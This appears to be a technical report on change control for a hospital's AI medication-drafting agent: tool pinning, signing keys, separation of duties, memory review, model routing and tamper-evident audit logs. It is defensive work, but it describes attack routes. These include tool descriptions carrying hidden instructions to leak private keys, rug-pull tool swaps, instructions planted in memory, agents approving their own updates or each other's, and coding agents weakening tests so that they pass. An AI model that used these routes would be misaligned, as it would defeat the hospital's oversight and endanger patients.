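A policy refers to a tool by name, so the tool can change while the policy stays the same. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. An MCP server gives each tool a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that lists its inputs. The agent's software passes the description to the model, which may follow it as an instruction.

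*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes an attack demonstrated by the company Invariant Labs. A tool description contained hidden instructions to read the user's private keys and include them in an innocent-looking input. In a "rug pull", a server shows a harmless tool description during approval and replaces it later. According to *MCP-38* (2026), current MCP clients do not alert users when a definition changes.

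The hospital can guard against this by pinning each tool definition to its hash. When a tool is approved, the hospital's software fetches its name, description and schema, puts them in a standard form so that stray spaces don't change the hash, and records the hash in the baseline. Each time the agent connects, the software fetches the definition again and recomputes the hash. If the hash differs, the software withholds the tool until someone has read and approved the new text. The software should repeat the check during long sessions, because a server can change its tools while the agent is connected.

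Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026. Among the 8,900 with more than one version, 40.6 per cent had changed silently, for example by rewriting a description while every identifier stayed the same. This figure includes harmless rewording. More worryingly, 370 servers had moved to a different host under the same registry name. The registry keeps no tool definitions, so the hospital needs to store the approved text as well as its hash. With only the hash, it could detect a change but not see what had changed.

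Pinning the definition does not pin the code that runs when the agent calls the tool. If the hospital runs the server, it can also record a hash of the code, but if a supplier runs it, the hospital sees only the definition and the answers. *ProbeID* (2026) sent the same requests to tools on 16 servers over at least 77 days, and seven tools began giving different answers although no server's recorded version had changed. Some tools return live data that should change, such as current conditions, so the hospital should test the drug lookup with questions whose answers are stable, like the maximum daily dose of paracetamol. In *ProbeID*'s simulated rug pull, checking tools by their answers reduced the share of corrupted calls from 6.3 to 1.7 per cent.

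### The life of a key

The hospital needs a release key in addition to the two keys in its baseline. It keeps this key away from the running system and uses it to sign each approved update. The agent's servers install an update only if its signature is valid.

Staff generate the release key inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs data without revealing the secret key. The device needs a good source of randomness, because an attacker could guess a predictable key. Staff then record the public key, its purpose, its owner and its expiry date.

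The secret key stays in the module, with an encrypted backup in a second one. A thief who copies a server's disk does not get the key, but anyone the module accepts as a user can still obtain signatures. The hospital must therefore control who can use the module as carefully as it guards the key.

Rotation replaces a key on a schedule, which limits how long a thief could use a stolen one. Staff first give the new public key to every server that checks signatures, then start signing with the new key, and finally configure the servers to reject new updates signed with the old one.

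Revocation withdraws a key immediately, usually because someone may have stolen it. A server that is offline at the time will keep accepting the key until it receives the revocation. A thief can also backdate a forged signature, so the hospital needs independent evidence of when it made each genuine signature.

At the end of a key's life, staff destroy the secret key and its backups but keep the public key for as long as anyone may need to check an old signature. Keys that encrypt data need more care, because destroying one makes everything it encrypted unreadable, including any logs the hospital still has to keep.

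The agent must not have access to the release key, because it could then approve its own updates, as could an attacker who took control of it through instructions hidden in a document. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) describes agents that can install new skills or modify their own code. In all four agents tested, the controls on file access ran at the same privilege level as the software that processed untrusted input. The agent must also be unable to change the program that checks signatures or the public key that program uses. If the agent could replace the public key with its own, it could sign updates that pass the check without using the hospital's secret key.

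### Requiring several people to sign

Under dual control, two people must act together. The hospital could set its security module to sign a release only after a pharmacist and a security officer each present a card and a code. The module still holds the whole key, so the hospital has to trust the device and whoever administers it.

Threshold signing splits the key so that no person or device holds all of it. Suppose any two of three staff should be able to sign. Let *s* be the secret key and *a* a random number, and take the line *f*(*x*) = *s* + *ax*, with all arithmetic done modulo a large prime. The pharmacist holds *f*(1) = *s* + *a*, the security officer holds *f*(2) = *s* + 2*a*, and an engineer holds *f*(3) = *s* + 3*a*. One share reveals nothing about *s*, but any two determine the line and therefore *s*. For example, 2*f*(1) − *f*(2) = *s*.

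The signers never need to calculate *s*. In the BLS signature scheme, the signature on a message *m* is *s*·*H*(*m*), where *H*(*m*) is a curve point computed from the message. The pharmacist computes *f*(1)·*H*(*m*) and the officer computes *f*(2)·*H*(*m*). Doubling the pharmacist's result and subtracting the officer's gives *s*·*H*(*m*), an ordinary signature that any server can check. Other schemes need more messages between the signers. The staff should generate their shares jointly, since anyone who chose *s* and handed out the shares would know the whole key.

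If signing requires two of three key shares, the hospital can lose one share and still sign, but a thief who steals only one cannot. Two careless signers can still approve a bad release. Each signer should compute the release's hash on a separate machine, because a single compromised machine could show both of them the wrong hash.

### What a key rotation can change

Even routine key rotation can change how the agent behaves. The hospital's key for the provider may also determine account settings, such as request limits and available models. If someone creates the new key under a different project with a lower limit, requests may fail on busy mornings. A new credential for the record system may carry wider rights than the old one if, for example, an administrator created it from a personal account. The agent might then be able to submit orders even though its written policy hasn't changed.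 After each rotation, the hospital should compare the rights of the old and new credentials and rerun some stored cases.

Rotating the key that signs log entries can break the log's chain of proof. An auditor who has only the new public key cannot check older entries. Even with both keys, the auditor needs evidence that the key was changed by the hospital, not by an attacker who truncated the log and continued it with another key. The hospital can link the two parts by putting the new public key in the last entry signed with the old key, and the hash of that entry in the first entry signed with the new key. Someone who stole the old key could also create such a link, so the holders of the release key should sign the handover too.

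### When an agent writes the change

Separation of duties doesn't settle who made a change when a coding agent wrote it. Suppose a hospital engineer asks an agent to rewrite the permission policy, then reads the result and approves it. The engineer set the goal and wants the work finished, so the hospital should treat the engineer and the agent as one party and have someone else approve the change. A second agent is a weak substitute for that person, particularly if it runs on the same model and tends to make the same mistakes. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) quotes an industry analysis warning that agents can approve their own requests by "routing through each other".

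The tests that check a safeguard need an owner outside the team making the change. A coding agent told to make every test pass could do so by weakening a test. At the hospital, the pharmacy's safety lead should own the test that confirms the agent can't submit an order. Engineers and their coding agents may run it but not edit it. Any change to the test should be a separate request with its own approver, and the new code should be run against the old test first.

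To check that the test still works, the owner also has to switch off the safeguard in a test environment and confirm that the test fails. In Jing's experiments, a code change silently disabled one of the faults that the tests were supposed to inject. The system's measured rate of safe failure dropped from 87.5 to 81.2 per cent, although its safety had not changed.

### A measured example of separation of duties

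Jing implemented separation of duties for an agent that runs commands on a Windows computer. A planner drafts each action. A policy gate then allows the action, refuses it or asks a human, and refuses it if the human does not reply. The gate follows 17 fixed rules and uses no language model. An executor carries out approved actions, and an auditor reviews the log on a schedule. The agent has no write access to the gate, its rules or the log.

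Each approval works only once and only for the exact bytes that the gate examined. Jing added both restrictions after tests showed they were needed. An early version tied the approval to a description of the action, so an agent could get a harmless file approved, replace its contents and run it. Checking the file's hash just before execution raised the block rate for tampering and forged-approval attacks from 61.3 to 90.3 per cent. Another version let an agent reuse an approval. The hospital could apply the same restrictions to its pharmacists' approvals, so that each one covers only the draft on the screen, lapses if the agent edits that draft and produces only one order.

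Jing then tried 117 disguised versions of forbidden actions. Without protection, 98.3 per cent succeeded. A gate that matched text reduced this to 43.6 per cent, and the full set of roles reduced it to 30.8 per cent. It fell to 7.7 per cent only with a sandbox, which limits where on the computer the agent can write. The last figure comes from a simulation. When Jing ran attacks against the real sandbox, 5 of the 66 that could test it took effect, a similar rate, but they were not the ones the simulation had predicted. One deleted a file on another disk, which the sandbox should have prevented.

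For comparison, Jing instructed three language models to seek approval before doing anything dangerous, and 94.7 per cent of the disguised attacks succeeded. This figure counts requests for approval as granted, on the assumption that an agent working alone would approve its own requests. A human who refused some requests would have stopped more attacks.

The protected system also blocked 6 of 54 legitimate tasks, or 11.1 per cent. The gate had allowed all six, but the sandbox permitted writing in fewer folders than the gate. With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be from 5 to 22 per cent.

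The gate added 4 to 6 milliseconds per decision when the log was empty, but its searches slowed as the log grew. Jing expects the log to reach 50,000 entries within a month or two at a few hundred decisions a day. At that size, finding a recent approval took 164 milliseconds. Searching from the end of the log reduced this to less than 1 millisecond, though finding the oldest entry still took 228 milliseconds.

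The log also lost 9.7 per cent of its entries when two processes wrote to it at once, and 31.3 per cent when eight did. A file lock stopped the losses but made each write take about 4.5 times as long. Without the lock, a hospital where several wards draft at the same time could lose part of its audit trail during normal use.

Jing found four defects in the system by running attacks and faults against it, and none by reviewing the design. One defect caused the system to refuse every request of two kinds, which made it look safer than it was. The experiments used a single computer and did not test colluding agents, so they do not show how well the design would work if the hospital let one agent approve another's changes.

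## Changes to memory and routing

The hospital's agent can start drafting differently without anyone releasing an update. It adds notes to its memory as it works, and the provider can send a request to a different model from the one the hospital approved. Neither event begins with a change request, so the hospital has to decide in advance how its change control will catch them.

### When a note is configuration

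The agent's notes are configuration if they alter how it does later tasks. The note that surgical patients should switch to tablets as soon as they can swallow works like a line in the system prompt, because it affects the draft for every later surgical patient. A note that one patient's blood sample went missing this morning is data. IT staff would normally treat both notes as data, like patient records, so neither would go through change control.

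To apply this test, the hospital can run its stored cases with and without the note, keep everything else fixed, and compare the drafts. Reading the note or checking whether the agent opened it is not enough. Tank and Nama (2026), in *The Regression Tax*, ran three agents on 486 office tasks, once without skills (written procedures that an agent keeps and reuses) and once with each of three skill libraries. Across all the comparisons, skills turned 553 failures into successes and 324 successes into failures. An agent always sees a short description of each skill but loads the full text only when it uses the skill. In 14 of the 81 new failures that Tank and Nama classified in detail, the agent had never opened a skill, so they attributed those failures to the descriptions alone. They ran each task only once per condition, so some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

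A fact about one patient can also affect another patient's treatment. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu et al., 2026) describes an office assistant that stores notes on one patient's diabetes treatment and copies them into a reply to another diabetic patient. The hospital should therefore keep such facts in the patient's record, where access rules apply, and out of the agent's memory.

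### Evidence that memory shifts behaviour

Al-Tawaha and colleagues measured what happens when an agent's memory fills up with ordinary work and no attacker is involved. They froze copies of the memory at intervals and ran the same 40 test requests with each copy, without letting the agent save anything new. They counted a violation only if the agent behaved safely without memory and the unsafe content came from a stored note. Counting errors over time would not have isolated the effect of memory. On one mailbox from the energy company Enron, violations mounted for agents with and without memory because the emails became more sensitive as the company neared collapse.

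In a simulated medical practice with about 4,000 interactions, the violation rate rose as notes accumulated. It reached roughly 30 to 50 per cent in memory designs that search widely through old notes, and stayed nearer 10 to 20 per cent in a design that favours recent ones. The requests had caused trouble in a pilot, so the figures show a trend but not how often such errors occur in practice. Shuffling the interactions did not remove the trend.

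Memory can also weaken an agent's refusals. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent summarise lessons from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks. When given those lessons, it refused 54.4 per cent of harmful coding requests, down from 99.4 per cent, although its weights had not changed. In another test, they simulated 100 rounds of customer service and checked the agent every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. The logs showed that it had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. A hospital that tests its agent once a month could miss a similar change for weeks, so it should test after each addition to the agent's memory.

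Agents that write their own skills can preserve a harmful procedure inside a useful one. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 21 combinations of agents and skill-writing methods, all on the same underlying model. Each agent alternated between malicious and harmless tasks, then did three harmless tasks in a new session that kept only its skills from the earlier one. All 21 combinations wrote unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in the new session. When harmless tasks replaced the malicious ones, average harm fell from 13.1 to 1.5 per cent.

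An attacker can also plant an instruction in an agent's memory. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five memory systems with 155 task sequences, adding a malicious instruction to a single tool result and then giving the agent ordinary tasks. When all the tasks in a sequence were of one kind, the agent carried out the instruction in a later session in 15 to 46 per cent of runs, depending on the memory system. Tuning the wording to each system raised the range to 30 to 71 per cent. Filling the memory beforehand with about 50 sessions of harmless conversation weakened the attack but stopped it in only one system. In the worst-affected system, the instruction still took effect in 45 per cent of runs, though on only 5.3 per cent of later tasks.

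Instructing the model to be careful with its memories only partly helps. When Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat memories as reference material, its refusal rate recovered to 66.9 per cent. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that outside content could make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini store false memories about a user, and that prompt-based defences worked inconsistently. The hospital therefore needs controls outside the model.

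### Controlling what the agent remembers

A provenance label records where a note came from, including the session, the text the agent was reading, the model version and any older notes it merged. The agent's software should write the label, because an attacker who can mislead the model could also make it misreport its sources. Labels matter most when an agent condenses its memory to save space. Pirch and colleagues warn that condensing can make a tool's error or planted text permanent. Labels also help with slower drift. *SKILL-KD* (2026) describes an agent that repeatedly revised a rule for extracting numbers from documents. Each revision was reasonable, but without links to the earlier cases, the rule kept moving towards the latest case. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) recommends logging every addition, refinement, merger, split and deletion.

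A snapshot is a read-only copy of the whole memory, identified by its hash. The hospital can put the hash in the log entry for each draft, so someone investigating a wrong dose can rerun the case with the notes the agent had at the time.

The review gate keeps a new note in a holding area that later sessions cannot read. Software runs the stored cases with and without the note. A pharmacist then sees the note, its source and every draft it changed, and decides whether to make the note permanent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a similar process for skills, with a sandbox test, a staging library, human approval and version control.

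Approved notes should also expire. *Always-On Agents* (2026) uses "skill drift" for a procedure that was correct when the agent wrote it but becomes wrong as circumstances change. For example, if the agent notes during a shortage that a ward is using a substitute antibiotic, the note should lapse after a few weeks unless a pharmacist renews it.

Rollback is harder for memory than for a prompt, because restoring last month's snapshot loses every good note written since, and deleting only the bad note may leave copies behind. Yang and colleagues found that agents wrote planted instructions back into memory as they acted on them. In one system, with the tuned wording, 63 per cent of the later sessions that retrieved the instruction retrieved at least one of these copies. The hospital should use the provenance labels to find everything the agent derived from the bad note, remove it all, and rerun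 its stored cases on the remaining memory.

### The objection that control makes memory useless

An agent whose memory is frozen will repeat mistakes that pharmacists have already corrected. Reviewing its notes can also make it less useful. Mao and colleagues built a gate that deletes unsafe passages from new skills and retires skills that later cause harm. On one agent, the gate reduced harm in the new session from 21.3 to 4.0 per cent, but it also reduced the share of harmless tasks completed from 53.3 to 40.7 per cent. They then added a check that a repaired skill still works on harmless tasks and a reversible quarantine for doubtful skills. With these additions, harm was 5.3 per cent and completion was 52.0 per cent, so the agent kept nearly all the benefit of its skills.

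Human review is a bigger obstacle. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, says manual checking cannot keep pace as agents multiply, and suggests testing new skills automatically, as programmers test new code. The hospital can have its pharmacists review only notes that affect the drug, dose, route or timing, and let software approve a note about layout if the stored cases show no other effect. The agent can also keep temporary notes freely within a session, provided the software deletes them at the end. A ward preference might then take a day to become permanent, which is a reasonable delay for a change that will apply to every patient on the ward.

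### Model names and pinned versions

A floating name, such as "deepseek-chat", is one that the provider can reassign to another model. A pinned version, usually a name with a date, refers to the same model for as long as the provider offers it.

Pinning fixes the weights if the provider keeps its promise. It does not fix the serving software, the hardware, any hidden instructions, the safety filters that inspect requests and answers, or load balancing, which spreads requests across servers and should not affect the answers. The effect of a routing fault can depend on where customers buy the model. Anthropic reported that its August 2025 fault affected at most 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests made through Amazon's Bedrock service, compared with the overall peak of 16 per cent. The hospital's baseline should therefore record both the model version and the company that serves it.

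### Routers and fallbacks

A router is software that chooses which model handles each request, typically to save money or to send hard questions to a slower model. OpenAI added one to ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. The Decoder reports that the share of paying Plus subscribers using reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, rose from 7 to 24 per cent. OpenAI later removed the router for free users, who then had to select a reasoning model themselves. The removal also stopped ChatGPT from sending users who showed signs of distress to models designed for such conversations. OpenAI justified this by saying its newer default model scored better on safety tests.

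A fallback is a second model that takes over when the first refuses or fails. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains how this works for requests that a safety filter declines. A customer can let Anthropic choose the fallback, but Anthropic does not publish which fallback it uses for each model and may change it. The customer can instead name up to three models, which lets a hospital, for example, limit fallbacks to models it has tested.

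A note stored in memory can change how a request is routed. According to Anthropic, the safety filters on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 check everything the model reads, including memory. If the neurology ward's notes mention botulinum toxin, which is both a medicine and a poison, a filter might stop an ordinary request that it would otherwise have allowed.

### Whether providers told users

In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a system that routed individual messages in sensitive or emotional ChatGPT conversations to another model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder reported that users got no notice of a switch, so they had to suspect one before asking.

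In February 2026, a subscriber to Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, noticed that it had become slower and felt different. A detailed log the subscriber posted in *Ask HN* (2026) showed a response from "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11" instead of GPT-5.3-Codex. The likely cause was a safeguard that rerouted accounts whose activity resembled hacking. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page said at the time that only a test version of the command-line program notified users of rerouting, and that other versions would do so within days. A company statement quoted in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* said that customers who called the model from their own software would get an error instead of a response from another model. An error suits a high-assurance system better than an unannounced substitute because, for example, a pharmacist who sees an error knows to write the order by hand.

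After the dispute over hidden limits on Fable 5, Anthropic said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*. Anthropic later named Opus 5 as the fallback for biology requests to Fable 5, so a hospital that had tested the earlier fallback would have had to test again.

Outages can also trigger rerouting. When an upstream provider had trouble serving GPT-5.3 Codex in July 2026, GitHub (2026) announced on its public status page that it was rerouting traffic automatically. Customers can learn from such a notice that an incident is under way, but they also need to know which answers it affected.

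### The arithmetic of a hidden route

Suppose the approved route produces a faulty draft 1 per cent of the time and another route does so 6 per cent of the time. If a share *w* of requests takes the other route, the overall failure rate is

(1 − *w*) × 1% + *w* × 6%

With *w* = 16%, the average failure rate is 0.84% + 0.96% = 1.8%. If the hospital allows a rise of one percentage point, this average is within its limit. But patients whose requests take the other route face six times the approved failure rate, and those requests account for more than half of all faulty drafts.

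A test on mixed traffic could easily miss this. In 200 cases, the hospital would expect about four failures instead of two, and the approved route alone would produce four or more about one time in seven. If the hospital sent all 200 cases down the other route, it would expect 12 failures.

The overall failure rate can also change when neither route has changed. If the share on the other route grew from 16 to 40 per cent, it would rise from 1.8 to 3 per cent. Engineers who looked only for a change in the models would not find the cause.

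### Recording and testing each route

For every draft, the hospital should log the model it requested, the model named in the reply, the company and endpoint that served it, and any failed attempts. It should check the model name in every reply because a switch is not always marked. After a fallback, Anthropic may send later requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour, and those replies omit the handover marker. The hospital can use the log to calculate a failure rate for each route, if the provider reports the route correctly. Two groups of servers running the same version would report the same model name, so the hospital may need outside monitoring to find a fault that affects only one group.

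The hospital should test each route by requesting its model directly, with the same prompt, tools and memory snapshot. The test cases should include the kinds of request that trigger the fallback, because these may be harder than average. The hospital should also test the handover. When Anthropic sends an answer piece by piece and a filter stops it partway, the fallback model continues from the unfinished text. If the hospital requests the whole answer at once, the fallback model starts over. The hospital should request whole answers, so that two models never write parts of the same medication order. It should block any route it cannot test and have pharmacists draft those orders by hand.

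## What an audit trail can prove

When a patient receives a wrong dose, the hospital needs to find out which prompt, model and notes the AI agent was using, and who had approved them. An outsider should also be able to answer these questions from the audit trail. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) requires that readers be able to detect any alteration of the record, and that the record link each technical event to the decision that authorised it.

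In one of their examples, which resembles the hospital's agent, a health system uses an assistant to draft notes after visits. Months later, its safety office finds that clinicians were late to follow up on many abnormal test results. Investigators need to know which version and prompts were active at each visit, how often clinicians accepted drafts almost unedited, and who approved expanding the assistant's use beyond the first users. In many organisations this information is scattered across supplier documents, configuration files and emails.

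### Records that serve other purposes

Telemetry is the measurements, such as response times and error rates, that engineers use to keep a service running. They may keep only a sample and overwrite it after a few weeks, which is fine for finding a slow server. Telemetry rarely includes who approved a release. Ojewale and colleagues similarly criticize tools that track training runs, which store settings and scores in detail but often omit who approved a change and why.

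A provider decides what goes into the changelog it writes for customers, so it can leave out what they most need to know, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic GPT-4o. It can also edit an old entry on a web page without leaving a trace.

The model's own explanation is weak evidence too. If a pharmacist asks the agent why it chose a dose, the model generates a plausible answer from the text in its context, and that answer may not match the computation that produced the dose. The model also has no way to detect that an engineer changed its routing last night. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) log the action the model proposed and leave out its written reasoning. They argue that the reasoning varies between providers and versions, that it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that a provider's contract may forbid customers to log it.

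### What an entry about an update contains

For each action, the Flight Recorder stores the proposal, the policy checks, any human approval, the command that ran and its effects. It also stores what the agent had read, hashes of the software, and the identity of any other agent that delegated the task. An entry about an update needs different fields. For the new prompt line about liquid medicines, the hospital might record the following.

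| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Number and time | Entry 412; 09:02 on 14 March, by the release server's clock |
| Item | System prompt |
| Reason | Request from the ward sister, with its reference number |
| Made by | The engineer, and any coding agent the engineer used |
| Approval | Entry 409, in which a pharmacist signed the new prompt's hash |
| Hash before | Hash of the prompt in the current baseline |
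| Hash after | Hash of the prompt with the new line |
| Test evidence | Hash of the full results, including every draft and the number of runs per case |
| Scope | One ward for a week, then all wards |
| Previous entry | Hash of entry 411 |

The approval has its own entry because Ojewale and colleagues treat decisions as separate events, each with an owner, a reason, a scope and any conditions. A reader can then see whether the approval came before the release. Ojewale and colleagues also include an entry type for waivers, which suits emergency changes. It records who allowed the departure from normal controls and when the permission ends.

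The pharmacist signs the hash of the new prompt because a name typed into a form shows only that somebody typed it. Bindschaedler and colleagues likewise recommend a signature that ties the approver to one specific action. When a coding agent wrote the change, the entry should name both the agent and the person who gave it the task. Surapani and colleagues argue that people should be able to trace every consequential agent action to a person, confirm that it was within what that person delegated, and contest it. They found few documented deployments that reliably allow all three.

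Some fields will be impossible to fill in. For a new model version from the provider, the entry should record that no hash of the weights is available.

The log also needs one fixed way to write each entry, because writing a dose as 5.0 instead of 5 changes the hash. JSON, a text format common in logs, allows such variation. The Flight Recorder uses a strict form of the binary format CBOR that fixes the order of fields and the form of numbers.

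### Hash chains

In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the entry at position *i*, *H* is the hash function, ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end, and *h*₀ is a fixed starting value.

Suppose entry 3 in a log of eight entries approves a new prompt for one ward. An engineer releases the prompt to every ward, then changes entry 3 to read "all wards". The entry no longer matches its recorded hash, *h*₃, so an auditor who recomputes the chain finds the alteration.

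An engineer who controls the whole log can also recompute *h*₃ to *h*₈, which produces a valid chain. The auditor can detect this only by comparing the chain with an earlier copy of *h*₈, or of any hash from *h*₃ onwards, kept where the engineer can't change it. A single copied hash, usually 32 bytes long, lets the auditor detect changes to any entry up to that point.

The newest entry is the easiest to remove, because the remaining seven still form a valid chain. Without an outside copy, tampering with the newest entry always goes undetected. Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. Using the chain alone, they detected edits and deletions at nine positions but missed those at the newest entry. They report this as 90 per cent detection, but the percentage depends on which positions they chose.

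The log is also vulnerable if the hospital protects entries with a secret key stored on the logging machine, because an attacker who breaks in can use the key to forge old entries. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee addressed this in a 1997 technical report on "forward integrity", and their *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (2001) developed the underlying theory. After each entry or short period, the machine computes a new key from the old one with a function that nobody can run backwards, then erases the old key. An attacker who breaks in at entry 900 finds the current key but can't recover the one that protected entry 899. An auditor who kept the first key somewhere safe can regenerate all the later ones and check every entry.

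*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method that requires little computation and also prevents the attacker from reading the older entries. Neither design can guarantee that entries written after the break-in are accurate, because the attacker then controls the machine that writes them.

### Merkle trees

Checking one entry in a hash chain is slow, because the auditor has to follow the chain from that entry to the latest hash. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, used a Merkle tree instead, which combines hashes in pairs. For eight entries, the logger computes:

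- a hash for each entry, *L*₁ = *H*(*e*₁) to *L*₈ = *H*(*e*₈)
- a hash for each pair, *A* = *H*(*L*₁ ‖ *L*₂), *B* = *H*(*L*₃ ‖ *L*₄), *C* = *H*(*L*₅ ‖ *L*₆), *D* = *H*(*L*₇ ‖ *L*₈)
- a hash for each half, *E* = *H*(*A* ‖ *B*), *F* = *H*(*C* ‖ *D*)
- the root, *R* = *H*(*E* ‖ *F*)

The logger signs the root and publishes it. Suppose an auditor has the root and wants proof that the log includes entry 3. The logger sends the entry and three hashes, *L*₄, *A* and *F*, without sending the other seven entries. The auditor hashes the entry to get *L*₃, joins it with *L*₄ to get *B*, joins *A* with *B* to get *E*, and joins *E* with *F*. If the result equals the root, entry 3 is in the log exactly as shown.

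Doubling the log adds only one hash to this proof, so a log of a million entries (about 2^20) needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach compared a 3-kilobyte proof with the 800 megabytes a hash chain might need. Their prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, far more than a hospital's drafts would require.

The auditor also needs to know that the logger only adds entries. Suppose the log had six entries last week, with root *H*(*E* ‖ *C*), and has eight today. The logger sends *E*, *C* and *D*. The auditor checks that *H*(*E* ‖ *C*) equals last week's root and that *H*(*E* ‖ *H*(*C* ‖ *D*)) equals today's. Both can match only if the first six entries are the same in both versions. If someone had altered entry 2, *E* would have changed, and no single value of *E* could produce both roots. Crosby and Wallach call this an incremental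 proof. The auditor can check each new root this way while storing only the previous root, not the log.

### Different logs for different readers

A dishonest logger can keep two logs, showing the hospital's auditor one in which a pharmacist approved the prompt and the engineers another without that approval. Each log has a valid tree and grows consistently from one week to the next, so neither the auditor nor the engineers can detect the deception alone.

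Crosby and Wallach propose that readers exchange the signed roots they have received, or that the logger publish each root where everyone sees the same one. If two signed roots for the same number of entries don't match, they are proof of misconduct.

A witness is an outside party that does this comparison routinely. It stores the last root it saw, asks for an incremental proof for the next one, and adds its signature if the proof is valid. Suppose the hospital accepts a root only with signatures from two of three witnesses. Two conflicting roots would need four signatures in total, so at least one witness would have to sign both. Witnesses don't need to read the entries, so a hospital could use one without revealing anything about patients.

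Certificate Transparency is the best-known system built on such logs. A web browser relies on a certificate to confirm which key belongs to a website, and many organisations can issue certificates for any site. Site owners once had little chance of discovering that an organisation had issued a false certificate for their site. As Nordberg (2014) points out in *Auditable logs?*, Certificate Transparency puts certificates in public logs built from the kind of tree that Crosby and Wallach describe. Major browsers now reject public certificates that lack evidence of being submitted to a log. This gives issuers a strong reason to log every certificate, but a false one can still do harm until someone notices it.

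### What this costs for an agent

Bindschaedler and colleagues combined a hash chain, Merkle trees and outside publication in the Flight Recorder. Every 100 events, the recorder builds a tree and computes *R*ₜ = *H*(*M*ₜ ‖ *R*ₜ₋₁), where *M*ₜ is the new tree's root and *R*ₜ₋₁ is the previous published value. If someone deletes a whole batch, the next published value no longer matches the remaining records. The recorder publishes only the 32-byte *R*ₜ and a link to the previous value. Both go on a blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers maintain together.

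Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. These figures come mainly from simulated agents, and a test on five real coding sessions showed the same pattern. Building and signing the publication at the end of a batch took around 30 milliseconds, and the recorder could do this in the background. The delay is trivial compared with the seconds a language model may need to answer.

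The cost of publication depends on the ledger and the batch size. Publishing 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost an estimated $6,885 on Ethereum and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. An attacker who takes over the machine can rewrite any events not yet published. At one event a second, a batch of 100 leaves at most 100 seconds of events exposed. If the hospital's agent drafts one order a minute, the same batch would take 100 minutes to fill, so the hospital should publish at fixed time intervals rather than wait for a full batch.

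The full system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and forked log in the tests. The chain and trees alone detected none of the forked logs. The results confirm that the software works as the mathematics predicts when there is an intact outside record to compare with. They do not measure how often a real attacker would be caught.

A blockchain is useful when two organisations in a dispute never agreed on a witness. The hospital and its provider can name a witness in their contract, and Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that this may be cheaper and simpler. For purely internal audits, they consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient.

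They also planted a failure in which malicious text in a document misled an agent, then searched the logs for the safety check involved. A text search of the plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned just that one. This advantage comes from the structured entries, so the hospital would have it even without hashes.

Ojewale and colleagues cover more of an AI system's life, from training to incident response. Their open-source Python library records technical events automatically and gives managers a command for entering approvals and waivers in the same hash chain. A checking program recomputes the chain and reports the first mismatch. They describe the integration effort as modest but give no timings, so the evidence on overhead comes from the Flight Recorder.

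### Does such a log make silent change impossible?

An organisation with a log like this might argue that nobody can change its AI system silently. The argument has four premises:

1. Every change creates an entry.
2. Nobody can alter or remove an entry without detection.
3. Every entry is true.
4. Someone compares the entries with the approvals.

Cryptography secures only the premise about altering and removing entries, and only with an outside copy of the root. The other three premises depend on how the organisation collects its entries and what it does with them.

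The hospital's log can miss changes, such as when an administrator edits the prompt directly on the server or the provider alters its serving software. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that their recorder does not guarantee a complete log, because it doesn't capture actions that bypass it.

Sequence numbers reveal some losses. If the release server numbers its events before sending them, a log that contains 41 and 43 but not 42 is missing an event. This would expose the kind of loss Jing measured when several processes wrote to one log at once. To detect a missing final event, the server should also send its latest number at fixed intervals. Sequence numbers can't reveal an event that was never numbered, so the hospital also needs a source that the person making the change doesn't control. For example, the storage system can report every write to the prompt file independently of the release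 server.

The hashes in the entries provide another check, since the "before" hash of each prompt change should equal the "after" hash of the previous one. Any difference means someone changed the prompt in between without an entry. This check would miss a change made overnight and reversed by morning, but the storage system's record would show it. The hospital could also configure its servers to refuse any update that lacks an inclusion proof, much as browsers do with certificates.

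None of this applies to the provider. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that organisations unwilling to share their logs exchange signed pointers that each identify a log entry and give a few harmless details, such as a model version and a hash. A provider could send the hospital a pointer for every change behind the endpoint. The hospital would learn that a change had happened and could later check that the provider was disclosing the original entry, but the provider would still decide which changes to log.

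**False entries.** A false entry can still have a valid hash. An engineer can record that tests passed when nobody ran them, or use a colleague's unlocked computer to approve a change. The test server should sign the complete results, and the approver should sign on a separate device. Where possible, two systems should record the same event. For example, the agent's log and the pharmacy system both hold the draft that a pharmacist approved, so a false version would have to be entered in both.

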